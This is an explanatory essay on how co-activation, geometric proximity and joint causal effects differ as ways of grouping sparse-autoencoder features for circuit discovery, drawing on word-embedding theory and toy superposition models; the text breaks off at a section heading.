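# Why features that fire together need not sit together, and what that means for circuit discovery

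## Features, circuits and three ways of saying that features belong together

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. Much of the work on language models begins by splitting a model's internal activity into features, which are directions that each seem to represent one property of the text, such as "this is legal prose" or "the subject of this sentence is plural". Even a small model can yield tens of thousands of features. To explain why the model refuses a request or how it picks the right verb form, a researcher has to find the few features that jointly produce that behaviour, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

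Investigators often group features first and test them afterwards. Two features may fire on the same pieces of text (co-activation), their directions may be nearly the same (proximity), or switching them off together may change the model's output (a joint causal effect). One of these relations may not imply the others. In word embeddings, an older technique for representing words as vectors, words lie close together when they appear in similar contexts, even if they never appear together.

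### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The numbers it computes as it processes the text are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the earlier contributions stay in the sum. This running total is the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel that every component reads from and writes to. In the small version of GPT-2, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

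Individual numbers in that list rarely have one clear meaning, so researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, and it has a strength on every input. Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. As a result, the directions overlap, and researchers can't simply read them off one at a time.

The usual tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. It has two halves. The encoder holds one vector per feature, multiplies the activation by it, adds an offset, and sets the result to zero if it falls below a cutoff. What survives is the feature's strength. The decoder holds a second vector per feature, multiplies each active feature's vector by its strength, and adds up the results. With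 the formulas that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give for the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - (W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1, \qquad f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f$ is the list of feature strengths, $\sigma$ is the cutoff, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder directions. The first term of $\mathcal{L}$ measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total strength of all features multiplied by $\lambda$. Without a further constraint, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate, so, as Barez and colleagues explain, designers typically fix the decoder vectors at length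 one.

Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studies public SAEs of this kind for Pythia-70M, a small research model. These SAEs keep only the 16 highest-scoring features out of 32,768 at each token. At the two layers Li examines most closely, they leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and some of what the model does may depend on this missing part.

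Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The two directions can differ.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. Barez and colleagues apply the term only to a structure that is causally relevant to the concept it represents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define features purely geometrically and leave open whether a given feature means anything. The geometric definition is safer for comparing ways of grouping features because it doesn't assume that an SAE's units play any causal role in the model.

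### Co-activation

To measure co-activation, an investigator runs the model and the SAE over a large body of text and records which features fire on each token. Suppose the text is 1,000 tokens long, features A and B each fire on 100 tokens, and they fire together on 50.

| | B fires | B silent |
|---|---|---|
| A fires | 50 | 50 |
| A silent | 50 | 850 |

The Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

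$$J = \frac{50}{100 + 100 - 50} = \frac{50}{150} \approx 0.33.$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It also uses the 850 tokens on which both features are silent:

$$\phi = \frac{50 \times 850 - 50 \times 50}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 100 \times 900}} = \frac{40{,}000}{90{,}000} \approx 0.44.$$

If A and B fired independently, they would coincide on about 10 of 1,000 tokens, so 50 is five times what chance predicts. Unlike Jaccard, phi corrects for the overlap expected by chance. If both features instead fired on 500 tokens and coincided on 250, exactly as chance predicts, phi would drop to zero but Jaccard would still be 0.33. Ranking pairs by Jaccard can therefore fill the top of a study's list with unrelated features that fire often.

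Both numbers come from the four counts in the table and don't depend on the features' directions. If you replaced the two decoder vectors with random ones and kept the firing record, you would still get 0.33 and 0.44.

The counts depend on choices that vary from study to study. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) passed 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, and counted a feature as firing only if its strength exceeded 1. They counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. By this definition, features for opening and closing brackets often co-occur, even if they never fire on the same token.

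Most of the work is running the model over enough text. Keeping a count for each pair of features adds to it, since a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Rare features are hard to assess. Two independent features that each fire once in 100,000 tokens will fire together about once in ten billion tokens, so a count of zero over ten million tokens is not enough to distinguish independent features from features that tend not to fire together.

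### Proximity

Proximity needs no text at all. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(d_A, d_B) = \frac{d_A \cdot d_B}{\lVert d_A \rVert \, \lVert d_B \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For decoder vectors of length one, it reduces to the dot product $d_A \cdot d_B$, and a single matrix multiplication gives it for every pair in the dictionary. Anyone who can download the SAE can compute it without the model or its training data.

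How large a cosine must be to count as close depends on the number of dimensions. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with cosines that typically differ from zero by only about 0.04. A cosine of 0.3, which would be unremarkable in two dimensions, is far outside that range. The cosine also depends on which vectors are compared. Two features can have similar decoder directions but dissimilar encoder directions, in which case they make similar contributions when active but fire on different inputs.

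One reason to expect nearby features to fire together is a suggestion by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and coauthors that some features lie at small angles along a curved surface, where neighbours respond jointly to similar data. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*. If it held in general, a quick calculation on the SAE's weights could replace a slow pass over text. The neuroscience slogan "fire together, wire together" does not support the same expectation, because it paraphrases a learning rule that Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. The rule, as quoted in *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, concerns how effectively one cell excites another after repeatedly helping to fire it, and does not say that co-active cells lie close together.

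### Circuits and joint causal effects

A circuit is a set of features or neurons, with the connections between them, that together cause a behaviour. Its members usually do different jobs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) traces how Pythia-70M chooses a verb after a phrase like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry the singular or plural information to the clause's end, where a third group promotes the matching verb form. A feature that fires on "athlete" and one that fires several tokens later can therefore belong to the same circuit, but counting which features fire on the same token would never pair them.

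To find such a circuit, Marks and colleagues had to measure how much each feature matters. They used pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and scored the model's output by the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They then asked how the score for "The teacher" would change if one feature took the value it has on "The teachers". Rerunning the model with that change gives the exact answer, but doing so for every feature takes far too long.

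Attribution is the shortcut that estimates each unit's influence from the gradient, which is how steeply the score rises or falls as the unit's strength moves slightly away from its current value. The estimate is this slope multiplied by the size of the intended change. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate the influence of every feature at once. Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so their experiments used a more compute-intensive version that averages the slope over ten steps.

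Attribution is weak here because it uses a slope, which describes small changes, while switching a feature off is often a large change. Li measured how much this matters for SAEs with a quota. On five public pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard attribution graph keeps the original set of active features fixed, so it misses any feature that becomes active. On Li's main pair, the median error in the predicted change was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats features with high attribution scores as a shortlist for direct testing.

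Ablation is the direct test: remove a unit's contribution and measure what changes. For a set $S$ of SAE features, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes subtracting their decoder contributions from the activation at every token,

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i,$$

and letting the model run on from there. Because the subtraction starts from the original activation, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place. Some researchers set the features to their average strength instead of zero, which keeps the activation closer to what the later layers normally receive.

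Measuring a joint effect takes at least three such runs: one without A, one without B and one without either. Suppose that removing A lowers a model's log-odds of refusing a request by 0.1, and removing B does the same. If removing both lowers it by 0.2, the two contributions simply add. If removing both lowers it by 2.0, each feature was compensating for the loss of the other, and an investigator who tested features singly would have discarded both. Alternatively, removing either one may lower it by 2.0 and removing both may lower it no further, as when A affects the output only through B. In each case A and B form a causal group, a set of units that interventions show to contribute jointly to an output, but the investigator can tell how they combine only by comparing the joint ablation with the single ones.

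Joshi and colleagues argue that even a very good record of which features fire when could not replace all this. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which separates questions about what occurs together from questions about the effects of changing something. Suppose features A and B both fire on court rulings. Later layers may use A to make legal vocabulary more likely and ignore B, and the firing record would look the same if they used both. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess-playing models, makes the same point about information that is present in a computation but never read. When an investigator instead sets a feature's value by hand, the text no longer determines that value, so nothing in the text can account for both the new value and the change in output.

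In their study of refusal, He and colleagues used the two kinds of evidence together. They picked candidate features by how often and how strongly each fired while a model declined a request for hacking instructions, then steered the model with those features to see whether it would refuse. Only the steering supports the claim that the features can cause refusal.

Interventions also rest on assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists several that papers often leave unstated, including that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the intervention does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. A successful ablation shows that the removed features mattered for the tested prompts under that kind of removal, but it does not show that they are the whole mechanism. Marks and colleagues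 report that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of Pythia-70M's performance on verb agreement, while explaining half of it takes roughly 1,500 neurons. However, the node count includes nodes for the SAEs' reconstruction errors, and performance dropped sharply without the error nodes in the residual stream. For the relative-clause case, they set a stricter threshold to have fewer nodes to annotate, and the resulting 86-node circuit accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance.

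Measuring a joint causal effect requires a working copy of the model, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, and a score for the output. Testing all 3,655 pairs in an 86-node circuit on 100 prompts takes about 366,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model. Testing all pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features on the same prompts would take more than 13 billion runs, so a method that needs less compute has to select candidate pairs first.

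## Word embeddings: words in similar contexts lie close, even if they never appear together

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one vector, which an algorithm computes from how words are distributed in a large body of text. Words, like features, can therefore be compared both by how often they appear together and by their directions in space. For the simpler algorithms, researchers can derive how co-occurrence determines the directions, which is much harder for the features of a language model.

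Most of these algorithms rest on the linguist Zellig Harris's distributional hypothesis. Levy and Goldberg summarised it in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) as the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. A word's context is usually the few words on either side of it, so two words can share similar contexts without appearing near each other.

Linguists already had names for these two relations between words. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology analysis* (Harispe, Ranwez and colleagues, 2017) traces them to structuralism, the school that grew out of Ferdinand de Saussure's work. Words have a syntagmatic relation when they combine in the same stretch of text, like "cat" and "eating" in "The cat is eating". The relation is paradigmatic when one word can replace the other, as "dog" can replace "cat" in that sentence.

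Syntagmatic partners appear together (first-order co-occurrence), while paradigmatic partners appear with the same other words (second-order co-occurrence), whether or not they appear together. Harispe and colleagues give the example of "father" and "dad", which rarely occur side by side but appear with the same other words. Lemaire and Denhière (2008), in *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity*, found a more extreme case. In 24 million words of the French newspaper *Le Monde* from 1999, "internet" occurred 131 times and "web" 94 times, but never together.

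Just as commonly, words that appear together lie far apart. *Mixing syntagmatic and paradigmatic information for concept detection* (Chartrand and Bouguessa, 2019) gives the example of "neural" and "network", which belong to the same topics in computer science texts but lie far apart in an embedding space. The two words are often adjacent, but neither can replace the other.

### Coffee, tea and cup

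A small table of counts can show the difference between lying close and appearing together. Each row below is one word's vector, and each entry is the number of times that word appeared near the word at the top of the column.

| | coffee | tea | cup | drink | milk | saucer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| tea | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| cup | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

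All three vectors have length 6, so the cosines are

$$\cos(\text{coffee}, \text{tea}) = \frac{4 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 2}{6 \cdot 6} = 1, \qquad \cos(\text{coffee}, \text{cup}) = \frac{0}{6 \cdot 6} = 0.$$

Coffee and tea have identical vectors even though they never co-occur. The vectors for coffee and cup are at right angles, although the two words co-occur four times. Those four co-occurrences are recorded under "cup" in coffee's row and under "coffee" in cup's row. Cosine similarity multiplies only entries from the same column, so it never multiplies the two fours together.

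In real text, coffee and cup would share some contexts. Suppose cup also appeared four times with "drink". Its cosine with coffee would rise from 0 to 0.37, entirely because of the shared context. If coffee and cup then co-occurred eight times instead of four, the cosine would fall to 0.17, because the extra co-occurrences lengthen each vector in a column where the other has a zero. With raw counts like these, appearing together more often can move two words further apart.

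### Pointwise mutual information and skip-gram

Raw counts are large for any pair of frequent words, related or not. Researchers usually replace them with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a context word $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}.$$

Suppose the six words in the table are the whole vocabulary, and that drink, milk and saucer never appear with one another. The full table then holds 44 co-occurrences, of which coffee and cup each account for 10. The PMI of coffee and cup is $\log(4 \times 44 / (10 \times 10)) = \log 1.76 \approx 0.57$, so they appear together more often than they would by chance. For coffee and tea it is $\log 0$, or minus infinity. To avoid infinite entries, many systems set all negative values to zero, which gives positive PMI (PPMI). Replacing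 the counts with PPMI leaves the cosines in the example at 1 and 0.

Skip-gram with negative sampling, which the word2vec software made popular, adjusts vectors as it passes through the text, without building such a table. Each word has a word vector $\vec{w}$, used when it is the word under study, and a context vector $\vec{c}$, used when it appears near another word. For each pair that occurs in the text, the algorithm draws $k$ random context words. It then adjusts the vectors to make $\sigma(\vec{w} \cdot \vec{c})$ high for real pairs and low for random ones, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

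Levy and Goldberg worked out what this procedure converges to. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times the pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for the totals of each word, and $|D|$ for the number of pairs in all. The part of the training objective that concerns one pair is

$$\ell(w,c) = \#(w,c)\,\log \sigma(\vec{w} \cdot \vec{c}) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log \sigma(-\vec{w} \cdot \vec{c}).$$

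The real occurrences of the pair push the product $\vec{w} \cdot \vec{c}$ up, and the random draws that happen to produce the same pair push it down. At the maximum the two forces balance. Setting the derivative to zero and using $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$ gives

$$\vec{w} \cdot \vec{c} = \log \frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k.$$

The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every product to take its ideal value independently of the others. In practice they have too few, and training fits frequent pairs more accurately than rare ones. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia with $k = 5$, 100-dimensional vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 39%, and 1,000-dimensional vectors by 7%.

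The formula multiplies a word vector by a context vector, so a trained skip-gram model encodes whether coffee and cup appear together in the dot product of coffee's word vector and cup's context vector. Most users discard the context vectors and compute cosines between word vectors, which measure how similar the words' contexts are. If coffee and tea have the same PMI with every context word, then $\vec{w}_{\text{coffee}} \cdot \vec{c} = \vec{w}_{\text{tea}} \cdot \vec{c}$ for every $\vec{c}$. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the two word vectors must be equal, whatever the PMI of coffee and tea with each other.

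This argument applies only to words with identical contexts, which no two real words have. Levy and Goldberg expected words with similar contexts to get similar vectors too, but they knew of no formal proof.

### Tests with artificial and real text

Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, tested this on artificial word pairs in which ten target words never appeared with one another. In one condition, all ten shared the same context words. In another, they had entirely different context words, but those context words shared the same contexts. In a British newspaper corpus, for example, "party" appears with "Communist" and "government" with "British", and both adjectives also appear with nouns like "authorities". In a control condition, the targets had nothing in common at either level.

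The study compared PPMI, skip-gram, and PPMI compressed to 300 dimensions by singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest approximation to a matrix with a given number of dimensions. The average similarities between target words, converted from distances to cosines, were as follows.

| What the target words have in common | PPMI | SVD | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same context words | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
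| Different context words that share contexts of their own | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing at either level | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

(Schlechtweg and colleagues number the levels differently: they call shared context words "first-order overlap".)

In skip-gram, words that shared contexts but never appeared together had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. Skip-gram and SVD also placed words close together when they had no context word in common, which plain PPMI did not, because skip-gram and SVD compress the data. PPMI gives every context word its own column, so "Communist" and "British" are as unrelated as any other two context words. A method with only 300 dimensions has to merge columns with similar values.

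The more distant relation produced the higher similarity, which looks odd. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspected that their set-up was the cause, because they had given the shared context words nothing in common with one another. When they generated new data with overlap at both levels, skip-gram and SVD gave those targets a cosine of 1 as well. They report no similarities for pairs that appear together without sharing contexts, like coffee and cup, so the simulation covers only the coffee-and-tea half of the example.

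Lemaire and Denhière measured both effects on real text, and their result seems at first to contradict this section's heading. They used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the table with SVD. They started with 2,000 paragraphs of French children's texts, then added 11,637 more, one at a time, and reran the analysis after each. For 28 pairs of associated words, such as "buy" and "shop", they recorded how each new paragraph changed the cosine between the two words' vectors.

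On average, a pair's cosine rose by 0.13 over the whole run. Paragraphs containing both words raised it by 0.34. Paragraphs containing only one of them lowered it by 0.15 or 0.19, depending on which word they contained. Paragraphs containing neither word, but at least three words that had already appeared with both, raised it by 0.05. The remaining paragraphs, which Lemaire and Denhière count as co-occurrence of third or higher order, raised it by 0.09.

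Direct co-occurrence had the largest positive effect here because LSA treats each paragraph as a context. Each column of its table is a paragraph, so two words in the same paragraph share a context, and this contributes directly to their cosine. In the coffee table each column is a neighbouring word, so co-occurrence does not contribute directly. The choice of pairs also matters, since all 28 came from asking children for the word they most associated with a given word.

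Individual pairs still varied. "Flour" and "cake" never shared a paragraph, but their cosine rose by 0.15, mostly through second-order co-occurrence. Sharing paragraphs added 0.26 to the cosine of "mill" and "flour", but it fell by 0.58 overall because paragraphs with only one of the words lowered it. Lemaire and Denhière concluded that co-occurrence frequency overestimates similarity.

### Similarity and relatedness in human judgement

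People make the same distinction when the instructions ask for it clearly. For years, many researchers tested embeddings against WordSim-353, a list of word pairs with human ratings from 0 to 10. Coffee and cup have a rating of 6.8, higher than car and train. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, attribute this to the instructions, which confused similarity with relatedness. Coffee and cup are closely related, but a drink and a container have little in common.

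Hill and colleagues wrote new instructions that contrasted similar pairs, such as cup and mug, with pairs that are only related, such as car and tyre. They had 100 people rate the WordSim-353 pairs again, and the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the old ones on pairs that other researchers had earlier classed as similar, but only 0.38 on pairs classed as merely related.

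Embeddings do not quite measure similarity as people judge it. In SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues' set of 999 word pairs rated by people for similarity, "smart" and "dumb" score 0.60 out of 10. But the two words fit into the same sentences, and Chartrand and Bouguessa note that words with the same neighbours tend to be either synonyms or antonyms. A short distance in an embedding space indicates that two words can fill the same slot, though their meanings may be opposite.

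### Removing the co-occurrences of the months

In real text, words that appear together usually also appear in similar contexts, so it is hard to tell which of the two accounts for the distance between their embeddings. January and February, for example, appear in the same sentences, and both appear with "snow". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* by editing the co-occurrence statistics directly.

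Their starting point is a theory of why the vectors of the twelve months form a circle, a pattern that other researchers had already found in language models. They work with a close relative of PMI that stays between −2 and 2:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their individual probabilities. Earlier work had shown that word2vec-style training approximately recovers the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, which are its strongest patterns of variation across the vocabulary. An embedding with $d$ dimensions keeps only about $d$ of these patterns.

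The theory then assumes a symmetry: how much more often than chance two months co-occur depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February are then in the same position as November and December. Any matrix of this kind has waves as its eigenvectors. Apart from a constant factor, month number $m$ gets the coordinates

$$\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \ldots\right).$$

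The first two coordinates trace a circle through the year, and the later ones add ripples to it. The sizes $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the Fourier coefficients of the function that relates co-occurrence to distance in the year. They typically shrink as frequency increases, so the circle dominates.

So far, the theory derives the positions of the months from how often they appear with each other, which is first-order co-occurrence. The perturbation experiment removes exactly this information. Karkada and colleagues took the matrix for the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia and set $P_{ij} = P_i P_j$ for every pair of months, as if the months co-occurred only by chance, which made all the month–month entries of $M^\star$ zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

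The months still formed a circle in the right order. The plot omits "May" because the word is also a verb. The dot products between the month vectors closely matched the original month–month co-occurrences, although the algorithm had never received them. The paper's abstract describes the change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment edited only the matrix entries between months and left the months' co-occurrences with other words untouched.

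The months form a circle because of how often they appear with those other words. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" appears more with August. In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero, and still recovered the order of the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", they did not recover the order.

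Their mathematical explanation treats the time of year as a hidden variable that affects many words at once. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, but editing the months changes only 144 entries however large the vocabulary is, so in a large vocabulary the edit is too small to disturb the leading patterns. As in the simulation, compression matters. If the embedding had as many dimensions as there are words, and if $M^\star$ had no negative eigenvalues, the dot products would reproduce the edited matrix exactly, including the zeros.

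Karkada and colleagues cite a similar earlier result for analogies. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" from the training text. The resulting embeddings could still complete analogies like "king is to queen as man is to woman".

The evidence from transformers is weaker. Karkada and colleagues fed Google's Gemma 2 2B sentences like "The month of the year is January" and recorded its activations at the last token. The months formed a circle that agreed well with the theory, and the 48 contiguous US states showed the slow geographic variation that the theory predicts for a map. Neither test removed co-occurrences. The experiments that did used only word embeddings, so they don't show that a transformer's circle would persist without those co-occurrences.

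*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from cycles to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur near each other hardly changes if both move up by the same interval, or if an inversion swaps major and minor. This symmetry predicts that the 24 major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, and the embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. In ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, the match was 0.91, but that prediction came from the dot products of ChordBERT's own activations, not from counts in the music. The second test therefore confirms that the activations have the symmetry but leaves open whether it came from the co-occurrences.

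### Why words that appear together often lie close anyway

Coffee and cup have a cosine of 0 only because the table is small and tidy. When Hill and colleagues tested word embeddings on SimLex-999, correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.098 to 0.414, compared with 0.67 between human raters. Every neural model they tested did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs than on the full set. They attribute this to embeddings overestimating the similarity of pairs like coffee and cup, because all these models learn from co-occurrence in some form.

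Similar words also tend to appear together. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) relates co-occurrence to WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, with "spaniel" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". On average, words close together in this hierarchy co-occur more often than chance predicts, and the excess shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. Synonyms also co-occur because writers avoid repeating a word and use another with the same meaning, a point Lemaire and Denhière take from a critique by French and Labiouse. In 2001, Peter Turney used only counts of web pages on which two words both appeared, and got 73.75% on a multiple-choice synonym test with four options per question.

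Related words can also end up close together because of how context is defined. "Coffee" and "cup" share few contexts if only the two words on either side count, but if the whole paragraph counts, both appear with "kitchen", "breakfast" and "café", and their shared topic brings their vectors closer. Hill and colleagues nevertheless found little support for many researchers' expectation that narrow windows would capture similarity and wide windows relatedness. Reducing the window from ten words to two barely improved skip-gram's match with human similarity ratings, and LSA did slightly better with the wider window. The narrow window did help with verbs and adjectives. Using grammatical relations as contexts instead of nearby words helped more clearly, especially on strongly associated pairs.

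Whether words that appear together end up close can also depend on how many vectors the algorithm gives each word. Karkada and colleagues describe a simplified version of word2vec in which each word has one vector, and the dot product of two vectors must reproduce how often the words co-occur. Applied to the raw counts of the six-word vocabulary, with as many dimensions as it can use, this version gives coffee and cup a cosine of about 0.89, while coffee and tea stay at 1. With separate word and context vectors, trained from the balanced starting point that Karkada and colleagues analyse, the same counts give coffee and cup a cosine of 0.

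First-order co-occurrence is still not a reliable guide to proximity. "Neural" and "network" often appear together but don't lie close, and the reverse holds for "internet" and "web". On a random sample of word pairs, though, the two measures would probably agree more often than they do in the coffee table.

### From words to features

If features behaved like words, features with nearly the same direction would be substitutes, like coffee and tea, and would often do the same job on different inputs. But the members of a circuit usually do different jobs in the same sentence, as in the verb-agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues traced, so they would be more like coffee and cup. Someone looking for a circuit would then do better to start with features that fire in the same stretch of text than with features that lie close together.

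The analogy with word embeddings can also be tested. From a record of which features fire on which tokens, a researcher can build a table of how often each pair of features fires together. Two features will have similar rows in this table if they tend to fire alongside the same other features. If the analogy holds, the closeness of two features should correlate more strongly with the similarity of their rows than with how often they fire together.

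There are good reasons to doubt that it holds in full. A position in a text contains one word, so coffee and tea compete for it, and skip-gram never has to represent both in the same place. Dozens of features can be active on a single token, and the model's activation has to carry all of them at once. If features A and B are both active, the SAE's reconstruction contains the sum $f_A d_A + f_B d_B$. With decoder vectors of length one, the component of this sum along A's direction is

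$$f_A + f_B \cos(d_A, d_B).$$

If features A and B both have strength 1 and the cosine between their decoder directions is 0.9, reading A's strength from its decoder direction gives 1.9, nearly twice the true value. This effect of one active feature on the reading of another is called interference. It puts pressure on a network to adjust the angle between two features according to whether they fire together. Skip-gram's word vectors are not under this pressure.

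Skip-gram and SAEs also have different training objectives. Skip-gram fits its vectors to co-occurrence statistics, which is why Levy and Goldberg could derive a formula for the result. An SAE fits its vectors to a model's activations, so co-occurrence can influence the decoder directions only indirectly, through the activations and through what the SAE gains by splitting them up one way rather than another. An SAE has two sets of vectors, as skip-gram does, but they play different roles. The product of A's encoder vector and B's decoder vector measures how much B's contribution would raise or lower the reading of A, not how often the two fire together.

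A word embedding also gives "May" one fixed vector for both the month and the verb. In Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues found that "May" lay off the circle of months when it was the whole prompt, but closer to it when a sentence made clear that it meant the month. In a transformer, the features active on a word depend on the text before it, so counts over word types can only partly predict their geometry.

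## Small networks with known features: how correlation sets the angles between them

Interference pushes apart features that fire together, while shared contexts pull word vectors together. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger in a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. Researchers therefore also train small networks on inputs made of features they chose. They know exactly when each feature fires and can read its direction from the network's weights.

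### Interference in a small autoencoder

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained such networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths through a narrow middle layer and rebuild it on the other side. There are $d$ features but only $m$ dimensions in the middle. Each feature $i$ has a vector $w_i$, and the middle layer holds the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the feature's strength $f_i$. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of this sum with the same vector $w_i$, adds an offset (the bias $b_i$) and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

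$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The weights are "tied", meaning the same vector writes and reads a feature. The first term is the feature's own strength times the squared length of its vector. The sum is the interference from every other active feature. If $m$ is at least $d$, every feature can have its own dimension, with unit vectors at right angles and no interference. If there are fewer dimensions than features, the network has to drop some features or store them in superposition.

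Suppose two features, A and B, have unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5, and the network has no bias. When both fire with strength 1, the network reconstructs each as $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. When only A fires, the network correctly reconstructs A as 1, but reconstructs B as 0.5 instead of 0. A bias of −0.5 would fix both errors, but A would then come out as 0.5 when it fires alone. Making the vectors orthogonal, with no bias, removes the error in every case. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so it pushes co-active features apart if there are enough dimensions.

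If A and B share the same vector, with a squared length of 0.5, and always fire together, each feature's output gets 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from its overlap with the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. The pair also takes up one dimension instead of two. But if A fires alone, both outputs are 0.5, so they don't show which feature was on.

When the two features share only one dimension, the main alternative is to point them in opposite directions with length 1. If one fires alone, it reads correctly, and the ReLU turns the other's reading of −1 into 0. If both fire, their vectors cancel and both read 0. The squared errors, summed over the two features, are as follows.

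| | One fires alone | Both fire |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, squared length 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opposite directions, length 1 | 0 | 2 |

Sharing a direction gives the lower average error if the two features have a Jaccard similarity above 0.2. Two unrelated features exceed that level if each fires more than a third of the time, so a small angle between two features does not prove they are correlated. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation in which Tom McGrath found that uncorrelated features can also share a direction in a network without a bias. When both features matter and fire often, their weights can both settle near $1/\sqrt{2}$, a squared length of 0.5, even with uncorrelated inputs.

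### Correlated and anti-correlated features in the 2022 experiments

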